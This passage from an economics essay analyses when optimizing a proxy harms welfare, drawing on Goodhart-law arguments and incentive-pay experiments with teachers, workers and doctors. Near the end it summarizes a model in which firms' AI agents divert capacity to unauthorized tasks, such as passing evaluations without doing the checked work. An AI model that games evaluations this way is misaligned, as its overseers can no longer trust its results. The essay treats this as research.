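In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that human value is fragile because losing one of its components could leave the future worthless. One of his examples is a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so repeats a single excellent experience forever. Another enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it can't enjoy them.

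As a claim about W, this is strong preference complementarity. Yudkowsky claims that more than one component is essential, though not that all are, and that no abundance of the others makes up for losing an essential one. His warning about the future also depends on the claim that an optimizer whose goals omit novelty will leave practically none. He argues that most possible optimizers would explore for a while and then repeat the best thing they had found.

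People can test the claim about W on themselves by comparing each imagined future with an empty universe. Anyone who would rather have one happy experience repeated forever than nothing does not regard novelty as essential, even if they find that future dismal. The answers may well differ between people, and between novelty and consciousness. I suspect, without survey evidence, that few would defend a universe of discoveries that nobody experiences.

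These thought experiments all set a component to zero, so they reveal little about partial losses. Suppose W has ten equally weighted components and one falls to 1% of its former level while the rest stay the same. Welfare falls to about 90% of its former level if the components are perfect substitutes, 63% if σ is 1, 9% if σ is 1/2 and 1% under fixed proportions. If σ is constant, being sure that a total loss of novelty would be ruinous implies only that σ is 1 or less. Whether most value is also lost when an AI system gets novelty slightly wrong depends on how far σ is below 1, so the interviewer should also ask about futures with a little novelty.

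Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI safety, argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that the fear of over-optimization depends on particular facts about human values. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Armstrong imagines a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards each turn spent on a left-hand square, and the other rewards each turn spent on a right-hand square. An unrewarded square lies between them. The robot assigns a higher probability to the left-hand function, so it goes left and stays there forever.

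That looks like over-optimization, but Armstrong points out that an agent with either reward function would favor such a policy if it didn't know in advance which function would get the higher probability, because moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle. But if each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Armstrong concludes that people fear over-optimization partly because they know their values are not linear. For example, they would not consider a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun an even trade.

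In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong makes the point more generally. Let U be a proxy and V the true goal, and suppose the two agree in familiar circumstances. Then 2U − V agrees with them there too. If optimizing U raises it from 10 to 20 while V falls from 10 to 5, then 2U − V rises from 10 to 35, so people whose true goal was 2U − V would benefit. To expect harm, we therefore need to know something about the true goal beyond its past agreement with the proxy.

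Commenters objected that 2U − V is defined to include the proxy, so it naturally does well when the proxy does. This is a fair reason to think such goals are rare, but it doesn't show that optimizing a proxy is enough to cause harm. One commenter offered a less contrived case, in which W is x² + y and the proxy is x. If the two goods share ten units of a resource, moving from an even split to x alone raises welfare from 30 to 100. Armstrong also notes that fragility weakens if we redefine the variables, for example by replacing several of them with something close to their minimum. In other words, σ depends on how we measure the goods.

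Armstrong's explanation, that values are nonlinear, is incomplete, as he partly recognizes. He says that if values were linear, there would be nothing to fear from over-optimization only if other problems were also solved, including the true reward function being missing from the candidates. A proxy that leaves out y has that problem. In the content-recommendation model, people valued the four attributes linearly, but optimizing two of them still reduced welfare because the frontier was curved. The fear of over-optimization therefore depends on particular facts about values or the feasible set, and nonlinear values are only one way to justify it.

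### Neth's balance conditions

Neth looks for conditions on W and the feasible set together. He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition and raises two objections to it. The first is that compactness is too weak to show that optimizing a proxy does harm. His example with the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and W = x + y satisfies compactness. But y cannot fall below zero, so maximizing x from a start of 2 units of each good raises welfare from 4 to about 4.25.

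Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes any W with a lower bound. To show that this makes it too strong, he passes x + y through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of outcomes doesn't change, and maximizing x is still a mistake, but compactness now fails. Like the sign of the cross-partial, compactness depends on the scale of W.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible welfare has at least one omitted good above its lower bound. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy misses the best outcome, because it drives all omitted goods to their lower bounds. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted good is above its lower bound at the start and every feasible state with that good at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Optimization then eventually leaves people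 worse off than they were at the start. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states are ranked, so neither requires a meaningful scale for W.

The table applies them to the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The rows with √(xy) are additions to Neth's example. Minimal Balance holds in every row, because the best state always has about 3.32 units of each good.

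| W | Start (x, y) | Lowest possible y | Welfare before | Welfare after maximizing x | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 | Fails |
| x + y | (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 | Holds |
| √(xy) | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | Holds |
| √(xy) | (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.04 | Fails |

In the second row, the goods are perfect substitutes, so there is no preference complementarity, but both conditions hold. People started near the best state and had a good deal to lose. In the last row, people do value the goods jointly, but y cannot fall below 1, and maximizing x leaves them slightly better off. Balance depends on both W and the feasible set, so finding that Balance holds is not evidence that people value the goods jointly.

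Preference complementarity makes Actual Balance easier to satisfy. With equal weights, a starting point of (2, 2) and a lower bound of zero on y, maximizing x reduces welfare whenever σ is below about 12.5, a range that includes goods most people would call close substitutes. From a poorer starting point of (1, 1), it reduces welfare only when σ is below about 1.9.

Neth supports the two conditions with the idea that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. His example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. If the significance of each paper falls to the minimum, he argues, no number of papers can make up for it. Balance requires less than this, because it only concerns the numbers of papers that the department could actually produce. The claim also may not hold for every starting point, since a department whose papers are already insignificant has little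 to lose by writing more.

Testing Actual Balance can take less work than estimating σ. With a single omitted good, people only have to compare their present situation with the best state that has that good at its lower bound. But someone first has to identify that state, which can't be done by surveying people's values.

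## Testing whether producing one good yields the other

Surveys can show how people value x and y, but not what happens to y when someone makes more x. Economists call goods complements in production for at least three reasons, only one of which is that making x yields y.

### Three relations with one name

The simplest relation is the by-product, as with beef and hides. It needs no work aimed at y.

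In Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense of complementarity, effort on one task only makes the other easier for the same person. A teacher who has marked her pupils' arithmetic papers knows what confuses them, so she can prepare a useful discussion in less time. But she still has to hold the discussion, and she may not do so if the school pays only for arithmetic.

Economists also call x and y complements when more x makes work on y more productive. For example, pupils who know their times tables may learn more from an hour of discussion. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week. Each hour of drill yields one unit of x, and each hour of discussion yields one unit of y, plus 20% for every unit of x. With no drill, y is 10. With two and a half hours of drill, y rises to 11.25, and with five it is back to 10. With ten hours of drill, y is zero because no time is left for discussion.

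The claim that rewarding x is safe because y comes with it holds only if y is a by-product of producing x. If producing x just makes work on y easier or more productive, it helps only while someone keeps doing that work. Many people do keep doing unrewarded work out of pride or habit, so the help can be real, but critics of the reward doubt that they will continue.

### The spillover rate and the net effect

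Even a real by-product may be too small. The *spillover rate*, θ, is the number of units of y that each unit of x yields as a by-product. Suppose a teacher moves effort from y to x, and each unit of effort makes one unit of x. It also makes θ units of y as a by-product, but it no longer makes the one unit of y that it used to make directly. The *net effect* on y of each extra unit of x is therefore:

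dy/dx = θ − 1

If θ is 0.6 and the teacher moves ten units of effort from discussion to drill, x rises by ten. The pupils gain six units of y from the extra drill and lose ten from the missing discussion, so y falls by four. A researcher who studied only the drill lessons would correctly find that they improve thinking, but would miss that thinking got worse across the whole school.

When all the effort added to x is taken from y, y rises only if θ is above 1. This condition is demanding because it means that effort spent on x produces more y than the same effort spent on y. In that case, a teacher who cared only about thinking would spend the whole day on drills.

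The condition is easier to meet if some of the extra effort doesn't come out of work on y. A teacher who used to go home at two and now stays until four to drill takes nothing away from discussion. If s is the share of the extra effort that comes out of work on y, the net effect on y is θ − s. If θ is 0.6, y rises as long as that share is less than 60%.

Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, derive a more general version for doctors. In their model, a medical practice invests in several underlying dimensions of quality, and each published measure reflects one or more of them. An unrewarded measure rises if it gains more from the dimension the practice improves than it loses from the dimension the practice neglects.

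### A randomized test

An experiment can measure the net effect directly. The experimenter rewards randomly chosen schools, clinics or workers for x, leaves the others as they were, and measures both goods in both groups. The difference in y divided by the difference in x is dy/dx.

The people who earn the reward must not be able to target the measurement of y. If teachers know which science questions are coming, they can drill those too, and the answers no longer show what pupils know about science. Merely knowing that someone will check y may also lead people to protect it for the sake of their reputation. They would have less reason to protect a good that nobody can observe.

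Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, suggest that this is why many earlier studies found little harm to unrewarded work. They cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor in which a journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The reports came in faster, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew who the referees were, got no worse. The referees' comments to the papers' authors, which were anonymous, got slightly shorter.

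Even a well-run test measures only the net effect and leaves θ unknown, because y could fall either when there is no by-product or when diverted effort outweighs a large one. To estimate θ, the experimenter could guarantee a fixed number of discussion hours and add drill on top. If the reward fails to raise x, the experimenter learns little from the test. And in a small experiment, y could fall by enough to matter without the change being statistically significant.

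### Why a past correlation is not enough

An easier approach is to check whether schools or clinics with more x also tend to have more y. They often do, but the correlation can have a common cause. A clinic with a good manager will probably have short waiting times and careful doctors, even if shortening the waiting times does nothing for care. Slack can also produce a correlation. An organization well inside its frontier can improve both goods at once, and we can't tell from its records of that period what will happen when it reaches the frontier and has to choose between them.

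In 2002 PacifiCare, a health insurer, announced bonuses for medical groups in California that reached a target on any of five measures of care, such as the share of women screened for cervical cancer. In 2003 it joined five other insurers in a program that made the potential bonuses about ten times as large. Mullen and colleagues compared the Californian groups with groups in Oregon and Washington that had contracts with PacifiCare but could earn no bonuses. Cervical cancer screening in the Californian groups rose, relative to the others, by 3.5 percentage points in the first year of the larger program and by 6.0 points in the second.

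Until 2004 neither program rewarded screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Relative to the comparison groups, chlamydia screening fell by 2.5 points under PacifiCare's own program and by 5.3 points in the first year of the larger one. There had been good reason to expect a rise, because chlamydia screening was highly correlated (around 0.5 to 0.7) with cervical cancer screening and with a rewarded blood test for diabetics. All three depend on identifying the right patients and getting them to come in, so one automated reminder system could serve them all.

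Mullen and colleagues suggest that adding chlamydia to a reminder system still costs at least a little, and the medical groups had nothing to gain by it. If so, work on the rewarded tests made chlamydia screening cheaper but did not itself produce any.

Even a small reward may not protect a good when other goods earn much more. Only PacifiCare rewarded doctors for prescribing preferred antibiotics, and that measure fell by about three points after the larger program began. The other results are less clear. Breast cancer screening hardly changed when it was rewarded, and Mullen and colleagues conclude that the programs brought neither major improvement nor notable disruption.

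A correlation over time can mislead in the same way. In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors for the quality of certain kinds of care. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) found that quality improved substantially between 2001 and 2007 on every indicator, rewarded or not. But unrewarded care had already been improving before the payments began, and by 2006–7 it was significantly worse than the earlier trend predicted, though Doran and colleagues describe the harm as small. The fact that both kinds of care improved over those years therefore doesn't show that improving rewarded care improved unrewarded care.

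The harm also took time to appear, so a one-year trial could easily have missed it. According to Medical Xpress' *Study raises concern over 'unintended consequences' of GP reward scheme* (2011), rewarded care improved significantly in the first year and then leveled off. Unrewarded care showed no overall effect in the first year but was behind its trend by the third. An earlier evaluation by Campbell and colleagues, which Mullen and colleagues cite, found that rewarded and unrewarded care improved about equally in 2005.

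The British evidence is weaker than a randomized test because it compares doctors' performance with a projection from their own past results. Progress might have slowed even without the payments if practices had already made the easy improvements.

### Teachers in India and Kenya

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, came close to the ideal test. They randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, to three groups of 100. One group received bonuses for individual teachers, another received bonuses shared by the whole school, and the third received no bonuses. The bonuses depended on pupils' average gains in mathematics and language and came to about 3% of a typical teacher's annual salary. Outside examiners also tested science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. In the first year, schools learned of these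 extra tests only a week in advance.

The table shows how far ahead pupils in the bonus schools were after two years, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread).

| Subject | Did it earn a bonus? | Lead over schools without bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |

The average lead in the two rewarded subjects was 0.22, enough to move a median pupil past about 9% of the others. Dividing the leads in science and social studies by this average gives net effects of roughly 0.5 and 0.8. The examiners also included questions that tested familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, and pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on these as on textbook-style questions. This is some evidence that rewarding test scores doesn't lead only to drill.

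Muralidharan and Sundararaman then asked whether the gains in science and social studies were by-products of the gains in mathematics and language. They calculated how much more each pupil had improved in mathematics and language than earlier scores and background would predict. Pupils with larger unexpected gains also did better in the unrewarded subjects, and gains in language predicted those scores more strongly than gains in mathematics did, especially in social studies. Once they adjusted for these gains, the bonus schools had almost no lead left in the unrewarded subjects. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that these schools did nothing different in science and social studies, and that learning in the rewarded subjects helped pupils in the unrewarded ones.

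That is plausible, since a child has to read a science question before answering it. But one teacher usually taught a class every subject. If the bonus made teachers livelier all day, the same pupils would improve in everything, and the analysis would give much the same result even if learning mathematics and language did nothing for science. There is also weak evidence that teachers diverted effort from science. In the second year, science scores in the bonus schools were about 0.05 standard deviations lower than the gains in mathematics and language would predict, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

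Social Programs That Work, which reviews evidence on social policy, calls the gains in science and social studies spillover benefits because the program rewarded only mathematics and language. Here, a spillover is any gain in an unrewarded outcome, so the term describes the net effect and doesn't imply that θ is large.

Much of the extra effort seems to have come outside normal lessons. Teachers in the bonus schools were absent as often as teachers in the schools without bonuses, but 16% of them said they had taught extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5% in the other schools. They also reported setting more homework and practice tests. If these reports are accurate, s was probably low, and even a modest by-product could raise y.

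Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) found a less encouraging result in Kenya. A Dutch aid organization offered prizes, such as suits and tea sets, to teachers at 50 schools chosen at random from 100. The prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a typical monthly salary and depended on the whole school's results in district exams. Pupils who missed an exam received a very low mark, so that teachers would not encourage weak pupils to stay away.

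By the second year, the program schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two-thirds of this gain came from more of the enrolled pupils sitting the exams, and the rest came from higher marks. The program had about zero effect on scores in the organization's own exam, which didn't count toward the prizes and in that year consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they didn't come to school more often or set more homework, and pupils dropped out at the same rate.

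This doesn't show that basic skills fail to spill over, because the pupils' basic skills may not have improved much. A school's score rises when more pupils sit the exam or when they learn never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, and neither improves basic skills. Pupils in the program schools did improve more on multiple-choice questions than on the others. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in broader learning, and the difference between the effects on the two kinds of exam is not statistically significant. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that broader learning got worse.

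They also find it hard to tell whether the countries, the tests or the programs explain why their results differ from the Indian ones. The form of the bonus may explain part of the difference. In India, pupils gained 0.28 standard deviations in the rewarded subjects when teachers earned individual bonuses, but only 0.15 when the whole school shared them, as in Kenya.

The result from India may not generalize, because payments for mathematics lowered reading scores in Fryer and Holden's experiment. School subjects that support each other under one program may compete under another.

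### Factory workers in China

Hong and colleagues studied a good, product quality, that workers believed nobody was tracking. Their experiment involved 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packing alarms and assembling parts of clocks. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected no more than 5% of the products and didn't note who had made them. Hong and colleagues hired inspectors to secretly check every item and trace each defect to a worker.

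After a period of normal work, a random half of the workers could earn a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the others received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by about 16% and the defect rate by about 72%. The 72% figure comes from analyzing the logarithm of the defect rate, which magnifies small changes near zero. The average defect rate rose less, from 1.2% of all possible defects with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus. Output minus defects still rose, so whether the extra output was worth the extra defects depends on how much a faulty alarm matters.

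The results differed by the workers' usual pay:

| Usual pay | Effect of the bonus on output | Effect of the bonus on the defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | Up 29% | Up 97% |
| Piece rate (pay per unit) | Up about 4% | No significant change |

The bonus did not significantly reduce quality among piece-rate workers, but they hardly produced any more than before, so this is weak evidence about how higher output affects quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already working near their limits. Any quality they sacrificed because of piece rates would have been lost long before the experiment. The factories had chosen their own pay systems, so other differences between them could also have contributed to the result. The version that Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) published in an economics journal likewise reports a significant trade-off only for workers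 on a flat wage.

Compared with normal work, the letter alone raised output by about 9% overall and by about 21% among workers on a flat wage. Defects did not detectably increase when workers were compared with their own earlier records, so these workers could evidently speed up without getting careless. Managers who had seen only the response to the letter would have expected the bonus not to harm quality either.

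Whether managers could observe quality seems to have mattered too. Hossain and List had earlier tested quantity bonuses at one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality.

### What might separate good results from bad ones

The quantities θ and s allow a rough comparison of the studies. None of the studies measured θ or s directly, so the two middle columns of the table are interpretations.

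| Setting | Likely by-product | Likely source of the extra effort | Unrewarded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian schools | Reading and arithmetic help in other subjects | Extra classes, homework and practice tests | Rose |
| Kenyan schools | Small, since much of the gain came from exam attendance | Exam-preparation sessions | No clear change |
| Chinese workers on a flat wage | None obvious, since packing faster doesn't make anyone more accurate | Idle time at first, then care | Fell |
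| Californian medical groups | None unless someone adds the unrewarded test to the reminders | Possibly work on the unrewarded tests | Chlamydia screening fell |

Slack alone doesn't explain the pattern. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a national study in which a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. The Chinese workers on a flat wage also had room to do more, as their response to the letter shows. Yet performance in the unrewarded subjects improved in India, while quality fell in China. One explanation is that slack keeps s low for a while, but y rises only if there is also a by-product. Where θ is zero, y can at best stay the same.

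Muralidharan and Sundararaman had two reasons to expect a by-product in India. Exams are so central to Indian schooling that good teaching and teaching for exams may not differ much there. They also cite evidence that taking frequent tests helps people understand and remember even material the tests don't cover. Neither reason would apply to a school where good teaching consists mainly of discussion.

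These explanations are tentative, because the studies differ in many other ways, including the size of the rewards and how long they lasted. A better test would offer the same bonus to teachers with and without idle hours, and measure performance in the same unrewarded subjects in both groups. If slack matters as much as it seems to, y should do worse among the busy teachers.

### Measurable stand-ins for unmeasurable goods

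Every unrewarded outcome in these studies was measurable. Science scores can stand in for curiosity or independent thinking, but they probably make the reward look safer than it is. Written science and language tests have a lot in common, so practice for one is likely to help with the other, but it is less likely to make a child curious.

Stand-ins for an unmeasured good also tend to be visible. PacifiCare had published reports on the quality of its medical groups since 1998, so a group that neglected unrewarded care risked its reputation. The Indian schools knew in the second year that the science tests were coming. The Chinese workers' defects are closer to an unmeasured good, because the workers had no reason to think anyone could trace them. Since people have a reason to keep up a visible stand-in, a fall in it is stronger evidence that the unmeasured good fell than a rise is that the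 unmeasured good rose.

Researchers can learn more by measuring several stand-ins that vary in how closely they resemble the proxy. In Kenya, the program raised scores on the prize formula by 0.22 standard deviations and marks on the exams behind it by about 0.14, but had roughly no effect on marks on the separate exam. Glewwe and colleagues cite a similar result from Kentucky, where Koretz estimated that a teacher incentive program raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined the rewards and by much less on another test. If gains shrink this much from one exam to another, there is little reason to expect them to extend to goods that no exam can measure.

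## Calculating the combined effect on welfare

Judging a reward requires knowing more than its net effect on y. If pupils lose half a unit of thinking for every unit of basic skills they gain, their parents may consider the change good or bad, depending on W and on how much of each skill the pupils already have.

### The joint condition

Suppose x rises by a small amount. Welfare changes directly at the rate W_x, the extra welfare per unit of x with y held fixed. It also changes through y, which moves by dy/dx for each unit of x and is worth W_y per unit. More x therefore makes people better off exactly when:

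W_x + W_y · (dy/dx) > 0

W_x and W_y describe preferences, and dy/dx describes production. Like σ, the condition depends only on how people rank outcomes.

Preferences affect the sign of the welfare effect only when y falls, because more x can't make people worse off if y rises or stays the same. People's exchange rate, W_y/W_x, is the amount of x they would give up to get back a unit of y. When y falls, welfare rises if the school gains more x than this for each unit of y it loses. For example, if each extra unit of x reduces y by half a unit, the school gains two units of x per unit of y lost, and the reward helps as long as parents would give up fewer than two.

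Either rate can change as optimization proceeds. In the content-recommendation example, the exchange rate stayed constant, and welfare changed direction because the frontier curved. If the frontier is straight, welfare changes direction only if the exchange rate changes.

The same comparison applies to the sensitivities (welfare gained per unit of resources) that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define. Moving a little of the budget from y to x raises welfare if x has the higher sensitivity. At the best state, all sensitivities are equal unless some attribute is at its lower bound, because otherwise moving more of the budget would raise welfare.

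### A teacher with ten hours

Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between drill (a hours) and discussion (b hours). An hour of drill yields one unit of basic skills, and an hour of discussion yields one unit of thinking. Each unit of basic skills also yields θ units of thinking as a by-product:

x = a, y = b + θa, a + b = 10

The teacher starts with five hours of each. The school then pays for x alone, and the teacher drills for all ten hours. The table shows welfare before and after under three welfare functions: the average, for which the goods are perfect substitutes; the geometric mean, for which σ is 1; and the minimum, for which σ is 0.

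| θ | (x, y) before | (x, y) after | (x + y)/2 | √(xy) | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | (10, 0) | 5 → 5 | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| 0.5 | (5, 7.5) | (10, 5) | 6.25 → 7.5 | 6.12 → 7.07 | 5 → 5 |
| 1.5 | (5, 12.5) | (10, 15) | 8.75 → 12.5 | 7.91 → 12.25 | 5 → 10 |

A welfare of 7.07 means that people consider the combination as good as 7.07 units of each skill. Bergstrom (2015) notes in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* that means of this kind fall as σ falls, unless the quantities are equal. The numbers therefore get smaller from left to right even before the school offers any reward, and the effect of the reward is the change within each cell.

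In the first row, drill does not improve thinking. Under the average, an equally valuable unit of basic skills replaces each lost unit of thinking, so welfare stays at 5. Under the other two functions, welfare falls to 0.

In the second row, y still falls by a third, but the by-product halves the amount of thinking lost per unit of basic skills, so the reward is worthwhile under both the average and the geometric mean. A production link can therefore justify a reward even if it is too weak to make y rise.

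In the third row, drill builds more thinking than discussion does, so y rises even though discussion has stopped. Welfare rises by 43% under the average and doubles under the minimum. The reward looks better here under joint valuation because the pupils were short of basic skills, the good that the school paid for.

### Where welfare peaks

Comparing welfare only at the start and the end can be misleading. In the second row, the minimum is 5 at both points, but it rises to 6.67 in between, when the teacher drills for 6.67 hours. A school that compared only those two points would conclude that the reward made no difference, although a weaker reward could have raised welfare by a third.

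At a peak between the two extremes, the left side of the joint condition is zero. Since dy/dx is θ − 1, this means that W_x/W_y equals 1 − θ. Bergstrom derives the formula that links this ratio of marginal values to the ratio of quantities when σ is constant. With w as the weight on x, the peak is where:

y/x = [(1 − θ)(1 − w)/w]^σ

This applies when θ is below 1. With equal weights and a θ of 0.5, welfare peaks where y/x is 0.5^σ. Since y is 10 − 0.5a, the peak comes at 10/(0.5 + 0.5^σ) hours of drill. The next table gives the best number of drill hours for several values of θ and σ, again with equal weights.

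| σ | θ = 0 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8 |

An entry of 10 means the teacher runs out of hours before welfare starts to fall. In the first column, the teacher starts where welfare is highest, so any move toward drill lowers it, and σ affects only the size of the loss. In the other columns, welfare generally peaks earlier when σ is lower.

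Errors about production can matter as much as errors about preferences. When σ is 1, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.5 moves the peak by 3.3 hours. Lowering σ from 1 to 0 while θ is 0.5 moves it just as far in the other direction. A school that surveys parents carefully but guesses at the by-product may still choose a badly wrong reward.

A low σ makes welfare peak earlier because the exchange rate grows 1/σ times as fast as the ratio of x to y. With a θ of 0.5, that ratio triples as drill goes from five to ten hours. If σ is 1, the exchange rate also triples, from 0.67 to 2, the level at which more drill stops helping. If σ is 1/2, it rises ninefold, from 0.44 to 4, and passes 2 well before the tenth hour.

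Environmental economists use the same relation to value nature as it becomes scarcer. Drupp and colleagues multiply their estimate of 1/σ, about 0.6, by the gap between the growth rates of market goods and nature's services. They find that the value of these services, measured in market goods, rises by about 1.7% a year, so it would double in about 41 years. A road through a forest may therefore be worth the damage at today's exchange rate but not at the rate that applies during most of the road's life. Allowing for this rise adds about 40% to the World Bank's valuation of a century of non-timber forest services.

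In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson added rising relative prices to a model of the climate and the economy. They found that this can change the warranted cuts in emissions as much as a low discount rate does, which gives nearly full weight to benefits in the distant future.

### Joint valuation can help or hurt

The usual rule that preference complementarity makes a reward more dangerous can fail in either of two ways.

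Suppose first that there is no by-product (θ = 0) and that the teacher starts with two hours of drill and eight of discussion, so the pupils are short of basic skills.

| (x, y) | (x + y)/2 | √(xy) | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Moving to five hours of each leaves welfare unchanged under the average but raises it from 2 to 5 under the minimum. Preference complementarity makes the early gains larger because the extra basic skills end a shortage, but it also makes the collapse worse if the teacher goes on to ten hours of drill. A school that tried the reward for a term and saw welfare more than double might well strengthen the reward, and better early results would make this more tempting.

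Now suppose that the teacher drills for ten hours and holds discussions for four, and that each unit of basic skills yields only a tenth of a unit of thinking. The pupils have 10 units of x and 5 of y. The teacher then adds ten hours of drill in the evenings without cutting discussion, so x doubles to 20 and y rises to 6. Because both goods have increased, welfare rises under all three measures, by a factor of 1.73 under the average, 1.55 under the geometric mean and only 1.2 under the minimum. Preference complementarity doesn't make the extra drill harmful here, but it does make most of it worth very little.

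What matters in both cases is which good is scarce. For small changes, the growth rate of welfare is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y. With equal weights in W, the share that y gets in this average is:

1/(1 + (x/y)^p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

As σ falls, welfare depends more on the scarcer good. When x is twice y, y's share is a third for perfect substitutes, a half when σ is 1, two-thirds when σ is 1/2 and about 94% when σ is 1/5. At σ = 0 it is 100%, so welfare grows exactly as fast as y and extra x adds nothing.

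Economists have found the same pattern in production. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as the result of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. In a simple version, if the amount of every task but one is infinite, output equals the amount of the remaining task. If the other amounts are finite, output is lower. Welfare in the teacher's case never falls below the amount of the scarcer good, because W is a weighted mean, whereas output in the paper's example is an unweighted sum. For two goods and a given σ, the two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so they rank outcomes the same way.

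Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Here the machines' tasks correspond to x, and the tasks that people would still have been doing correspond to y. The figure is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industries automated and when. It also concerns how tasks combine into output, so it isn't an estimate of σ for any two things that people value.

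Damage to the scarcer good also lowers welfare more than equal damage to the other good. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking a single link can do great damage. In the teacher's case, if welfare is the minimum of the two skills, a pupil with 10 units of basic skills and 5 of thinking gains nothing from another unit of basic skills but loses a fifth of their welfare if they lose one unit of thinking.

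### By-products that do harm

Raising cattle produces manure as well as hides, and a rancher who is paid only for beef will produce more of both. For an unmeasured harm, z, the joint condition gets another term:

W_x + W_y · (dy/dx) + W_z · (dz/dx) > 0

W_z is negative because more z makes people worse off. If making x yields more z, the new term lowers the reward's total effect on welfare, so the danger now comes from a strong production link.

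We can also treat a harm as the loss of a good, such as clean water. θ is then negative. Suppose the pupils start with 5 units of each skill and the teacher adds drill in the evenings. Each extra unit of basic skills now reduces thinking by a quarter of a unit, perhaps because the drill puts pupils off asking questions. Many parents would at first accept losing one unit of thinking (y) for four units of basic skills (x).

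With equal weights, welfare peaks where y/x is 0.25^σ. Under the geometric mean, welfare rises from 5 to 6.25 at x = 12.5, then falls. If σ is 1/2, it peaks at 5.56, when x is about 8.3. Under the minimum, welfare falls from the start. Under the average, it rises until the pupils' thinking falls to zero. If the extra drill replaced discussion, each additional unit of x would reduce y by 1.25 units, and welfare would fall from the start under all three functions.

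The harm may be a higher risk of loss rather than a certain loss. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that install AI capacity for profit. Their AI agents divert some of this capacity to an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work it is meant to check. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. An owner deciding how much capacity to install considers the firm's own profit but takes the probability of the loss as given. Profitable output therefore acts as the measured good and the added risk as an unmeasured harm.

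In the one-sector version, a small coordinated cut in capacity raises welfare under Pinter's conditions, but with two sectors, expanding capacity in one of them can raise welfare instead. Pinter tried 27 combinations of reward weights and found that a small expansion of the second sector raised welfare in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, total diversion did not fall, but the economic gain outweighed the extra risk. In another variant, where diversion is more dangerous in one sector than in the other, total diversion falls while the probability of the common loss rises, and welfare still increases because the gain in production outweighs the added risk. Assessing the effect on welfare therefore requires calculating the harm and comparing it with the gain, rather than just adding up the harmful activity.

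These examples use illustrative numbers. To get a sense of realistic ones, Pinter asked several AI models for plausible values in the one-sector version. Their central answers implied a probability of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%, but two of their 36 scenarios implied about 68% and 83%. These estimates come from a survey of opinions, and knowing the probability of a loss isn't enough to decide whether the output is worth the risk.

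In Pinter's model, unlike the teacher's, prices let the demand for goods affect how agents behave. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices. When device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which gives AI agents at software firms a reason to return to useful work. Higher wages have the opposite effect. With the risk of a common loss held fixed, the price effect outweighs the wage effect only if the elasticity of substitution between software and devices is below 1 + 1/ℓ, where ℓ measures the importance of labor in production. Pinter sets ℓ to 0.4, which makes the threshold 3.5.

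The elasticity here describes how the two goods combine into the final product that people consume. It can also affect diversion, so dy/dx sometimes depends on what buyers want. The teacher, who is paid only for x, drills for ten hours whatever parents think of the result. But where customers' payments reflect a shortage of the other good, joint demand can improve the production response as well as make that response matter more for welfare.

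### Units and weights

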